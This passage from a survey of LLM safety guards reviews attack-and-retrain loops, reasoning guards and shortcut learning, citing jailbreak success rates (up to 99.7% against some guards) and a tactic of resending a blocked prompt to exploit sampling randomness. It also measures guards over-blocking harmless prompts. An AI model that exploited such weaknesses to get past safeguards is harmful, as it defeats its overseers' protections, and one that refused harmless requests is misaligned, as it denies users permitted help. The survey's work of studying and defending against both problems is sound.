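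There are also signs of forgetting. The second attacker succeeded on 31.2% of tasks against the second guard. Against the third guard it was the strongest attacker, ahead of the fourth attacker's 39.1%, so its success rate must have risen by about eight points even though the attacker had not changed. No attacker was the strongest against every guard, so Man and colleagues deployed the guard from the second round, which had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates. A developer who took the last version would have had a slightly worse guard after twice the work. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of methods that improve attacks and defences by variation and selection, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that later versions inherit whatever changes a system accepts, so developers need to control which ones persist.

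FORK levelled off much sooner than DARWIN, whose guards were still improving on unfamiliar attacks as the pool grew to 200 strategies. A plausible reason is that FORK's attackers learned only from the same 65 pairs, while DARWIN's pool kept taking in new strategies from outside. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

### How a loop can go round in circles

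Forgetting becomes a bigger problem when it repeats. Imagine two attacks and two guards, with these invented success rates:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 60% | 20% |
| Translation attack | 20% | 60% |

Repeated retraining can lower the attack success rate in every round without ever producing a better guard. Suppose role-play attacks succeed against guard A 60% of the time. Training against them produces guard B and lowers their success rate to 20%, but the attacker switches to translation and succeeds 60% of the time again. Training against translation lowers the rate to 20% but restores guard A, so the attacker returns to role-play. The developer can repeat this cycle indefinitely and report a two-thirds reduction each time.

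The way out is to train against both attacks at once. Dinan and colleagues did this by keeping the messages from every round. DARWIN keeps its old strategies in the pool, so the attacker can return to them at any time. FORK keeps all earlier attackers and guards and calculates which mixture of them to train against. If $M$ is the table of success rates, $x$ gives each attacker's share of the mixture and $y$ each guard's, the attackers' mixture solves

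$$\max_{x}\, \min_{y}\; x^{\top} M\, y.$$

The mixture of attacks is the one that succeeds most often against the guards' best reply. In the example, it is equal parts role-play and translation, which succeeds 40% of the time against either guard. Any other mixture would succeed less often against one of them. A new guard can get below 40% against this mixture only by handling the two attacks better on average, so trading one weakness for the other no longer looks like progress. FORK also gives every earlier version a small chance of being drawn, so that none drops out of training completely.

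Man and colleagues tested whether a guard benefits from training against earlier versions of an improving attacker as well as the latest one. They evaluated the guards on new tasks with a different attacker. Attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time against the guard trained with the full method, 36.2% against one trained only against the latest attacker, and 35.8% against one trained against an attacker that never evolved. An improving attacker apparently helped little if the guard trained only against its newest version, though each figure comes from a single training run.

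In the same test, adding a guard reduced successful attacks much more than the loop did. Without a guard, 95.0% of attacks succeeded. An untrained guard with only basic instructions cut this to 39.3%, and the loop cut it by a further 8.2 points. An untrained guard that gave no reasons for its rejections did just as well as the trained one, at 30.3%. The loop mainly improved usefulness. Agents completed 68.4% of their legitimate tasks under attack with the trained guard, compared with 58.6% with the guard that gave no reasons.

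### When the attacker stops improving

A loop of attacking and retraining depends on the attacker to keep finding different errors in the guard. An attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat whatever worked, so the guard increasingly trains against the same kind of attack. *DARWIN* warns that repeatedly fine-tuning a language model to write attacks may also make it lose techniques that once worked. If that happens, the guard no longer trains against them.

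Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, report that a single attacker and a single defender settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much. They point out that this failure is hard to notice because the defender's training score keeps rising when the attacker stalls, just as it would if the defender were improving.

Their remedy is to train four attackers and four defenders together. Every 50 rounds, the method drops the weakest member on a side and replaces it with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. The ranking also rewards members for differing from the others. As Dong and colleagues note, attacks that behave differently can expose different weaknesses, so a slightly less successful attacker may be worth keeping if it does something the rest don't.

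The second part of the method concerns how each member learns whether it did well. Several members on the same side face the same request and the same opponents, and each one's score is its own reward minus the average reward of its peers:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq i} R_k$$

Two attackers might earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 on an easy request and 0.3 and 0.1 on a hard one. Comparing each attacker with the other gives +0.2 and −0.2 on both requests. Comparing every attempt with the overall average of 0.45 would reward the worse attempt on the easy request (+0.15) and punish the better attempt on the hard one (−0.15), so the attackers would learn which requests are easy instead of which attacks are good.

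Pahwa and colleagues designed the method mainly for code security, where the attacker hides a vulnerability in a change to a program and the defender has to spot it. Training with a population raised the defender's accuracy on programs it had not trained on from 59.3% to 64.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Training against an attacker that never changed raised it to 60.8%, and training against one adapting attacker raised it to 61.4%, so most of the gain appeared only with a population. When the team removed the replacement of weak members and the credit for being different, accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the attackers used a narrower range of ways to hide their changes.

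To check whether both sides were improving, the team tested each against the other's starting version. The attackers' success against the initial defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the initial attackers rose from 62% to 89%. Against the current defenders, the attackers' success averaged 14% with no clear trend. Both sides had improved, but the balance between them had not changed, so the team could not have seen the improvement from the defenders' training score alone.

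The team then used the same method to train a guard against jailbreaks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against a chat model behind each guard, and how many harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-blocking, were refused.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Trained once on labelled examples | 9.2% | 3.5% |
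| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Populations, scored against the overall average | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Populations, scored against peers | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The pattern is the same as for code. A loop with one attacker improved on one-time training by only one point, and the populations roughly halved the attack success rate with little change in refusals. However, WildTeaming supplied disguises both for these test attacks and for part of the guard's training data, so the table compares the training methods fairly on familiar kinds of attack but is weaker evidence about new ones.

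### Facing another loop's attacker

A guard's success against an attacker depends as much on the attacker's skill as on the guard's. *DARWIN* compared seven attack programs against the same unmodified Qwen3Guard, allowing each up to 60 tries per HarmBench request. The weakest got 58.7% of the requests through, and the strongest, DARWIN's own, got 99.7% through. Testing with only the weakest program would have made the guard seem far safer than it was.

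A guard trained in a loop also has an advantage against that loop's attacker because it has learned the attacker's habits. To test models without this advantage, DARWIN's developers used their attacker on four chat models that other researchers had trained in two earlier loops, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. The attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, needing an average of 3 to 21 tries. These results show that a model can go through repeated rounds of attack and retraining and still have almost no resistance to an attacker from outside its loop. The figures don't transfer directly to guard models, though, because these chat models had learned to refuse requests themselves and had no separate guard.

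FORK is a milder example. Two rounds of training lowered attack success by 18.3 points, from 51.0% to 32.7%, against the loop's own attackers on its training tasks. With new tasks and another language model as the attacker, the same training lowered it by 8.2 points, less than half as much. The tasks and the attacker changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Pahwa and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested their trained jailbreak attacker on a guard from outside their loop. It got 27.8% of its prompts past that guard, WildGuard, and 9.3% past the loop's own guard. WildGuard had not been trained against that attacker, so the comparison favours the loop's guard.

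Some guards developed through repeated rounds of attack and refinement also do well against attackers from outside the loop. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps refining its defence policies while an attack generator refines its attacks. The guard cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an outside attack program, from 29.4% to 8.4% on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on a small Llama model. This is more convincing than success against the loop's own attacker. Even so, AutoDAN-Turbo was far from the strongest attack program in DARWIN's comparison, where it got 79.2% of requests past Qwen3Guard.

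In the test with held-out families, DARWIN's own guard faced unfamiliar attacks that did not adapt to it. In the comparison of versions, the attacks did adapt, but they came from the program the guard had trained with. Neither test included an unfamiliar attacker who could adapt to the finished guard, which is what a deployed guard is most likely to face.

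## Do guards that reason before judging resist attacks better?

An attack-and-retrain loop changes a guard's training examples. Another approach has the guard write out an analysis of the text before it gives a verdict. This helps most when the guard must apply a policy it never trained on. When the policy is familiar, the best-controlled comparisons on fixed test sets find a gain of about one point or none. In the most striking adaptive test, an attacker beat a reasoning guard on nearly every request, but that guard gives its verdict before it writes any reasoning.

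### The argument for reasoning

Supporters of reasoning guards argue that a guard that must first state a request's purpose is harder to fool with a disguised request than one that reacts to wording. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which its guard caught a harmful request hidden inside an invented scenario.

A second argument is that reasoning could help a guard catch harms that were missing from its training data. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to live in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent or being noticed. Google's ShieldGemma let the question through, and none of the four categories of harm it was trained on covers trespassing. A guard that reasons over a written policy could catch the question without retraining if the policy mentioned such crimes.

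Explanations also help people find mistakes. Liu and colleagues had three annotators use GuardReasoner's explanations to review cases where it disagreed with the official label. Correcting the labels raised its average F1 on prompts from 81.1 to 89.9. The increase overstates GuardReasoner's accuracy, because the annotators reviewed only those disagreements and had read its explanations. But GPT-4o's score also rose, from 78.0 to 81.3, so some of the original labels were probably wrong.

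A weakness of the first argument is that the guard writes its analysis after processing the attacker's text, so a prompt that states a false but convincing purpose could distort the analysis just as it could distort a direct verdict.

### Three ways to train a reasoning guard

To train GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples, most of them from WildGuard's training data, and had it write the reasoning steps leading to each label. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce reasoning steps and then a verdict. Because GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the steps, the guard learned from justifications of known answers.

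The next stage concentrates on hard cases. The guard analyses each example several times with some randomness, and the team keeps the examples it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each one, training compares an analysis $r^{+}$ that reached the correct verdict with an analysis $r^{-}$ that reached the wrong one:

$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r^{+})}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^{+})} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r^{-})}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^{-})}\right)$$

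Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the current guard assigns to an analysis and its verdict, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct analysis becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the guard may move from its starting point. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples the guard usually gets wrong.

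RSafe uses reinforcement learning and needs no written examples of reasoning to copy. It starts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is given a list of forbidden categories and told to reason step by step before answering. The model makes several attempts at each of about 10,000 labelled examples. Each attempt earns a small reward for following the required format and a further reward if the verdict is also correct. As in the method of Pahwa and colleagues, training depends on each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for all attempts at the same example.

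Suppose a correct verdict gets a total reward of 1 and a wrong verdict in the right format gets 0.1. If three of four attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.775, so training makes the three correct attempts more likely (an advantage of +0.225 each) and the wrong one less likely (−0.675). If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the guard learns nothing from that example. RSafe therefore also learns mostly from cases it sometimes gets wrong. Unlike GuardReasoner, it can keep whatever kind of reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

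*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reverses the order. The first token it writes is a risk category, whose probability serves as the confidence score, and an explanation follows only if the developer wants one. Its training examples, 2.8 million in all, have labels and explanations that one language model wrote and another checked. Training maximises

$$\log P(\text{category} \mid \text{text}) + \log P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{category}, \text{text}).$$

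The developers argue that training the guard to explain its verdicts pushes it towards verdicts it can justify. That may improve the guard during training, but in use it gives the explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't change the verdict.

### Reported gains on adversarial test sets

All three guards scored well on test sets that contain attacks, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner improved most on benchmarks with adversarial prompts, citing its 5.4-point lead over the runner-up on ToxicChat. But fewer than 2% of ToxicChat's messages are jailbreaks, and GuardReasoner had trained on other messages from the same collection. GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard 88.9 on WildGuard's test set, which has a far larger share of jailbreaks. On HarmBench's prompts, GuardReasoner scored 91.9, seven points below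 WildGuard.

RSafe was not trained on WildGuard's data, so WildGuard's adversarial prompts were a fairer test of how well it generalises. It scored an F1 of 66.8 on them, compared with 60.9 for Llama Guard, the best of three other guards. When Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe the test set's own list of harm categories, without retraining it, its F1 rose to 71.7 on adversarial prompts and from 84.5 to 89.9 on plain ones. The gap between the two kinds of prompt therefore stayed at about 18 points.

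YuFeng-XGuard averaged an F1 of 97.6 on three collections of attack prompts, ahead of Qwen3Guard in strict mode (93.7) and gpt-oss-safeguard (92.4). Its training data may explain much of this lead, because the developers built the guard's categories and much of its training set on S-Eval, whose attack set is one of the three collections. *DARWIN* found a similar pattern in tests on fixed prompts. YuFeng-XGuard caught 92.0% of the harmful prompts from S-Eval but only 75.5% of those from HarmBench, whereas Qwen3Guard caught 52.0% and 98.2%. The two guards share a base model family and gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the differences probably come from their training data.

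### Removing only the reasoning

A fair test trains the same base model on the same data twice, once with reasoning and once without. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) did this with a small Llama model and GuardReasoner's training data. One version learned to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a similar comparison at NVIDIA with a larger Llama model, WildGuard's data, and reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

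The table shows average F1 in these tests and in the ablations from the GuardReasoner and RSafe papers. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner's ablation, 1 billion parameters | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| GuardReasoner's ablation, 8 billion parameters | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| RSafe's ablation, six benchmarks | 71.5 | 81.8 |
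| Sreedhar and colleagues, standard benchmarks | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Na, Llama model | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Na, T5 model | 80.0 | 73.0 |

The large gains in the first three rows are probably due in large part to weak comparison models, since nearly all of the advantage disappears against a competent one. In GuardReasoner's ablation, the 8-billion-parameter guard without reasoning scored 78.9 when trained on WildGuard's data alone. Adding three more datasets lowered its score to 67.5, largely because it became much worse at recognising refusals. Na trained a much smaller Llama model on almost the same mixture, also without reasoning, and it scored 81.4.

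RSafe's comparison has a similar problem. Reinforcement learning without reasoning improved the model by only about two points over the version with no reinforcement learning, so the method may work poorly when there is no reasoning to vary. Ordinary supervised training on the same labels would have been a stronger comparison. The team also ran this ablation only on its six standard benchmarks, not on WildGuard's adversarial prompts.

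Na repeated each training run three times, and the results varied by at most 0.4 points, so the tie on Llama is unlikely to hide a large gain. The worse result on T5, an older design, may reflect that model's difficulty writing long outputs, and Na treats this result as supporting evidence only.

Na also investigated why the reasoning made no difference. When the guard wrote several analyses of the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier that read the guard's internal numbers gave almost the same estimate of harm, about 0.67, early in the analysis and just before the verdict. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is usually settled before it reasons. The repeated analyses are weak evidence for this, because sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. The internal estimates are stronger evidence, and they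 are consistent with GuardReasoner's training on justifications of known answers. RSafe was trained differently, so the conclusion may not apply to it.

### Strict thresholds and wrong labels

Guards with similar average F1 can perform very differently at the very low false positive rates needed to screen millions of harmless messages. Na's LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that does not reason, had a slightly higher average F1 than the reasoning guard (82.9 compared with 82.1). At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

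Na's explanation is that reasoning pushes the guard's confidence towards 0 or 1. Once the guard has written an analysis that ends in "harmful", it gives that verdict a probability near 1, even if the case was borderline. If, for example, 3% of harmless prompts get nearly the same top score as most harmful ones, no threshold can separate them, and a developer who wants a false positive rate of 1% has to let most harmful prompts through.

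The comparison does not prove that reasoning caused the gap, because LeanGuard and the reasoning guard also differ in design. The same measurement for the Llama model trained without reasoning would separate the two effects, but Na did not report it. Until someone does, developers who plan to run a reasoning guard at a strict threshold should first test it at that threshold.

The test of wrong labels leaves a bigger gap in the evidence, because Na did not run it on a reasoning guard. Na flipped some of the training labels at random and retrained the encoder. With 30% of the labels wrong, the encoder's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. This shows that the encoder is robust to random errors, but not that a reasoning guard is less robust. Random errors are also easier to cope with than realistic ones. When Ferrao and colleagues relabelled borderline prompts from WildGuard's training data, they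 changed "safe" to "harmful" much more often for adversarial prompts than for plain ones. Errors with this pattern could teach any guard to treat harmful prompts as safe when they are disguised.

### Reasoning as training material

Training a guard on written reasoning may improve it even when it answers directly. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to work in two modes, with half the examples teaching it to reason first and half to answer directly. On standard benchmarks, it scored 84.6 when reasoning and 84.7 when answering directly, compared with 83.2 for the model trained without reasoning.

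Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger but less clean test of the same idea in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They trained Roblox Guard, a guard model from the gaming company Roblox, on about 384,000 examples, roughly two-thirds of which included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained another version with all the reasoning removed. Removing it lowered F1 on 10 of 13 benchmarks and raised it on the other three, for an average loss of 1.1 points. In speed tests, the guard's typical output was only 20 tokens, too short for a written analysis. The comparison therefore probably measures the effect of training on reasoning, not the effect of reasoning before judging.

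The losses do not fit the idea that reasoning mainly helps against disguised attacks. Removing it lowered the score by 4.4 points on responses in the Aegis 2.0 benchmark but by only 1.0 on WildGuard's prompts, which include many jailbreaks. On Roblox's own benchmark, which its staff built by attacking a language model by hand, removing the reasoning raised F1 from 79.6 to 82.3. Nandwana and colleagues suggest that this benchmark contains more straightforward violations. That is possible, but it makes the ablation weak evidence that reasoning protects against attacks.

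Sreedhar and colleagues also found that reasoning guards scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks whether they were trained on WildGuard's data, which includes many jailbreaks (84.1), or on the plainer prompts of Aegis 2.0 (84.6). They infer that reasoning makes a guard less dependent on complex training prompts. But the benchmark prompts may be too plain to reveal a difference. WildGuard's gains from adversarial training prompts were small on public benchmarks and much larger on disguised prompts.

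### What longer reasoning buys

Sreedhar and colleagues directly varied the length of the reasoning used to train guards. The original reasoning averaged about 15 sentences, or 300 tokens. The team had DeepSeek-R1 shorten it and trained separate guards on the different lengths. They then tested the guards on standard benchmarks and on custom policies, such as a ban on tax advice.

| Reasoning | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies | Extra time per text |
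|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 84.5 | – |
| One sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 | 35% |
| Full length | 84.1 | 87.8 | 171% |

One sentence of reasoning worked as well as fifteen on standard benchmarks, but the full analysis added another 2.4 points on custom policies. A guard can learn a fixed policy during training, but it has to work out how an unfamiliar one applies to each text, so it makes sense that longer reasoning helps with custom policies.

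*YuFeng-XGuard* reports a much larger effect for ordinary Qwen3 models that had not been trained as guards. When enforcing new rules for an online shop, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 49 without reasoning and 92 with it. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, reasoning raised its score from 7 to 71. YuFeng-XGuard itself scored 91 and 75 on the two tests without reasoning. Its developers trained it on texts paired with invented rules, some of which reversed the original verdict, so it had to learn to follow the rule instead of judging the text alone. Training for changing policies can apparently replace much of the reasoning, with less computation for each text.

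None of these tests of length included an attacker, and a small gain on fixed prompts can nearly disappear when an attacker gets many tries. Suppose reasoning cuts the share of disguised prompts that a guard misses from 15% to 10%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed on 65% of requests instead of 80%, but one with 60 tries would succeed on more than 99% either way.

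Reasoning can also introduce a weakness. Guards often generate their analysis with some randomness, so the same prompt can get different verdicts. When Sreedhar and colleagues had a reasoning guard judge each training example four times, it was right all four times on 85% of them, and on some of the rest it was right only two or three times. An attacker could exploit this by resending a blocked prompt unchanged. Developers can prevent that by removing the randomness or by storing and reusing earlier verdicts.

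### The attack on YuFeng-XGuard

*DARWIN* reports the most dramatic result for an adaptive attack on a guard described as "reasoning-centric", YuFeng-XGuard. With up to 60 tries per HarmBench request, the attacker got 99.2% of requests past the guard, needing 3.7 tries on average. It got about as many past Qwen3Guard.

That is strong evidence against relying on YuFeng-XGuard alone, but it doesn't test whether reasoning before judging helps. DARWIN's developers used the guard's initial verdict without generating the explanation, which would have made no difference because it comes after the verdict. The result therefore applies to YuFeng-XGuard as people would normally run it, but not to guards that reason first, such as GuardReasoner and RSafe.

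Weaker attackers did find YuFeng-XGuard harder to beat than Qwen3Guard. The table shows success rates on HarmBench with the same budget.

| Attack program | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 58.7% | 44.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 79.2% | 64.7% |
| MAJIC | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| DARWIN's attacker | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Training on explanations may have contributed to the 14.5-point lead against the two weaker programs, but the guards also differ in their training data and categories. The lead nearly disappeared against the two stronger programs.

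### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could test whether reasoning itself makes a guard harder to attack by training two guards from the same base model on the same prompts and labels. One would learn only the verdicts. The other would learn to give verdicts both with and without reasoning first, like the model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained. Comparing the second guard's two modes would show how much reasoning before a verdict helps, and comparing its no-reasoning mode with the first guard would show how much training on reasoning helps.

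The developer would set each guard's threshold to produce the same false positive rate, for instance 1%, on a mix of ordinary harmless prompts and disguised benign prompts. An attacker would then develop new attacks against each guard, with the same number of tries per request. Reusing attacks written for the label-only guard would favour the reasoning guard, because those attacks weren't designed to mislead a written analysis. The developer should still test each guard on the attacks that succeeded against the other. If the reasoning guard blocked most of these, but attacks developed for each guard succeeded equally often, reasoning would have changed which attacks work without making successful attacks harder to find. The attacker should also get a second run with access to the written analysis, because anyone who downloads an open guard can read it.

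Attack success rates after 1, 10 and 60 tries would show whether any advantage lasts or only delays the attacker. The test would need more than 1,000 requests per guard. At that size, with success rates near 50%, the difference between two guards has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to detect a one-point advantage like those on fixed benchmarks. Training each guard several times would help separate the effect of reasoning from random variation in training.

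GuardReasoner's largest version writes about 260 tokens per text, compared with 17 for the same model without reasoning, and takes about two and a half times as long. The developer could use the same amount of computing to run a larger label-only guard, or several that vote, and test that system under the same attack budget. If it resisted attacks equally well, robustness would be no reason to use a guard that reasons.

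## Does adversarial training make guards block harmless text?

Adversarial training can make a guard block more harmless text. The attacks in its training data often share a style, and the guard may learn to flag the style instead of the harm. Developers can prevent much of this by adding harmless text in the same style to the training data. This works well on prompts that resemble the added text, but much less well on harmless text from other sources.

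### How a style becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer's training data contains 1,000 role-play prompts, 950 of them harmful. A guard that flags every role-play prompt will classify 95% of them correctly without working out what any of them asks for. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Odd formatting and the word "ignore", which is common in prompt injections, can also become shortcuts. If the developer adds 900 harmless role-play prompts, flagging every role-play prompt is right only half the time, so the guard has to learn something else.

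Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. They expect a shortcut when a surface feature $\phi(x)$ of a prompt reveals much more about its label $z$ than the intent does:

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

If the labels are correct, intent determines the label completely, so no word or format can predict it better. But a model can learn to detect a word or a format much more easily than an intent, so it may learn to rely on the word even if the word predicts the label slightly less well.

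Li and colleagues found that chat models trained to resist prompt injection can refuse harmless text that comes late in the prompt, where many training sets for such defences place the attack. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% before that training. These models are not guards, but developers train injection detectors on similar attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which studies such defences in AI agents, warns that adversarial training can strengthen shortcuts when its examples cover only a narrow range.

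### InjecGuard and the NotInject test

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, an early test of whether injection detectors react to single words. They ranked words by how often they appear in injection attacks and in ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The team checked the sentences by hand.

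The table shows how the detectors of that time did. The last two columns come from other test sets.

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
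| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The first column means little without the last, because a detector that flagged nothing would let every NotInject sentence through. Llama Guard 3 let almost all of these sentences through but caught few attacks, because it is designed to detect harmful content rather than attempts to override instructions. The first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 sentences. Its broad "injection" label, which Meta later dropped, may explain much of this. ProtectAI's detector flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three.

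Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, in two stages. They first trained a small encoder on a large collection of attacks and harmless prompts. Then they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged had to be a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

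Their ablation also measured the effect of adding only attacks. The team had generated 435 extra injections in formats that were rare in the data, such as emails and spreadsheets.

| Training data | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With extra attacks and harmless trigger sentences | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

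The extra attacks made up less than 1% of the training data, yet the detector flagged 11 percentage points more of the harmless NotInject sentences. It flagged slightly less of the other harmless text, so a developer who tested only on that text would have concluded that over-blocking had decreased.

The repair probably works less well elsewhere than it does on NotInject. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences and NotInject's test sentences from the same instructions, although Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself. Adding the training sentences cut errors by almost two-thirds on NotInject, but by only about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, on a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

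Adding more sentences also made InjecGuard block less harmless text but miss more attacks. With 500 added sentences, it let through 74.6% of the harmless NotInject prompts and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it let through 92.6% and caught 71.1%. The team chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, so the final scores are slightly inflated.

### Newer guards on the same sentences

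Prompt Guard 2 flags much less harmless text than its predecessor. The first version flagged every NotInject sentence with three trigger words, while Li and colleagues found that the second flagged 11.5%. When they removed the trigger words, Prompt Guard 2's rate fell to 1.7%, and the rate for ProtectAI's detector fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

The team regards these drops as evidence that surface words cause the false alarms. This is convincing for these two detectors, but Deepset's rate fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%. Deepset also flagged about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so its problem is much broader than a few words.

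Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran NotInject on eight guards in *Safety Reconstructed*. The table shows the share of harmless sentences each guard flagged. Each column covers 113 sentences, so one false alarm raises a guard's rate by 0.9 percentage points.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
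| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

These rates are far below those of 2024, but they don't show that guards have stopped learning shortcuts. All eight guards are built to detect harmful content, whereas most of the detectors in the 2024 table are built to detect prompt injections. Llama Guard 3 is in both tables and made exactly one error in each.

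Guards that detect harmful content also rely on shortcuts. Lek and colleagues also tested guards on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, and the largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, flagged 20%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it was also worse at detecting harmful text on the team's other benchmarks.

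Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard to make shortcuts less rewarding. Most guards learn to predict one token, the verdict, and a single suspicious phrase may be enough for that. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score for a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}),$$

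and it flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Every word therefore affects the verdict. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 in the comparison and no false alarms on NotInject, but it still flagged 12% of PHTest. ShieldGemma had no NotInject false alarms either, with an ordinary design, so that result alone is weak evidence for the new method.

### What happens without disguised harmless prompts

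An ablation in *DARWIN* gives the clearest causal evidence because it changes only the harmless training prompts. The full method disguises harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones. One variant leaves the harmless prompts undisguised, and another removes them. The table shows the share of harmless test prompts that each guard allowed. PIQA contains everyday questions about physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on topics close to those of a jailbreak benchmark.

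| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The result in the last row is expected, because a guard that trains only on harmful prompts can lower its loss by flagging everything. The middle row is more informative because that guard also trained on many harmless prompts, though every disguised prompt it saw was harmful. It blocked more than 18% of PIQA's everyday questions, compared with about 1% for the full method. One possible reason is that the test put each question and its answer choices into a single prompt, which may have looked unusual enough for the guard to treat it like the disguised prompts it had learned to block.

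Recall on harmful prompts rose in both variants. By recall alone, the guard that blocked three-quarters of JBB-Benign would have looked better than the full method. DARWIN's developers suspect that recall rose because the variants filtered more cautiously, not because they recognized intent better. They did not test this explanation by comparing the variants at equal false positive rates.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

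Developers often check for over-blocking with XSTest or OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts written by hand around dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts, which language models wrote by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound harmful.

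Both tests were made to measure how often chat models refuse harmless requests. For a guard, the equivalent is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that a user can sometimes get past a chat model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing, but a prompt that a guard blocks never reaches the model.

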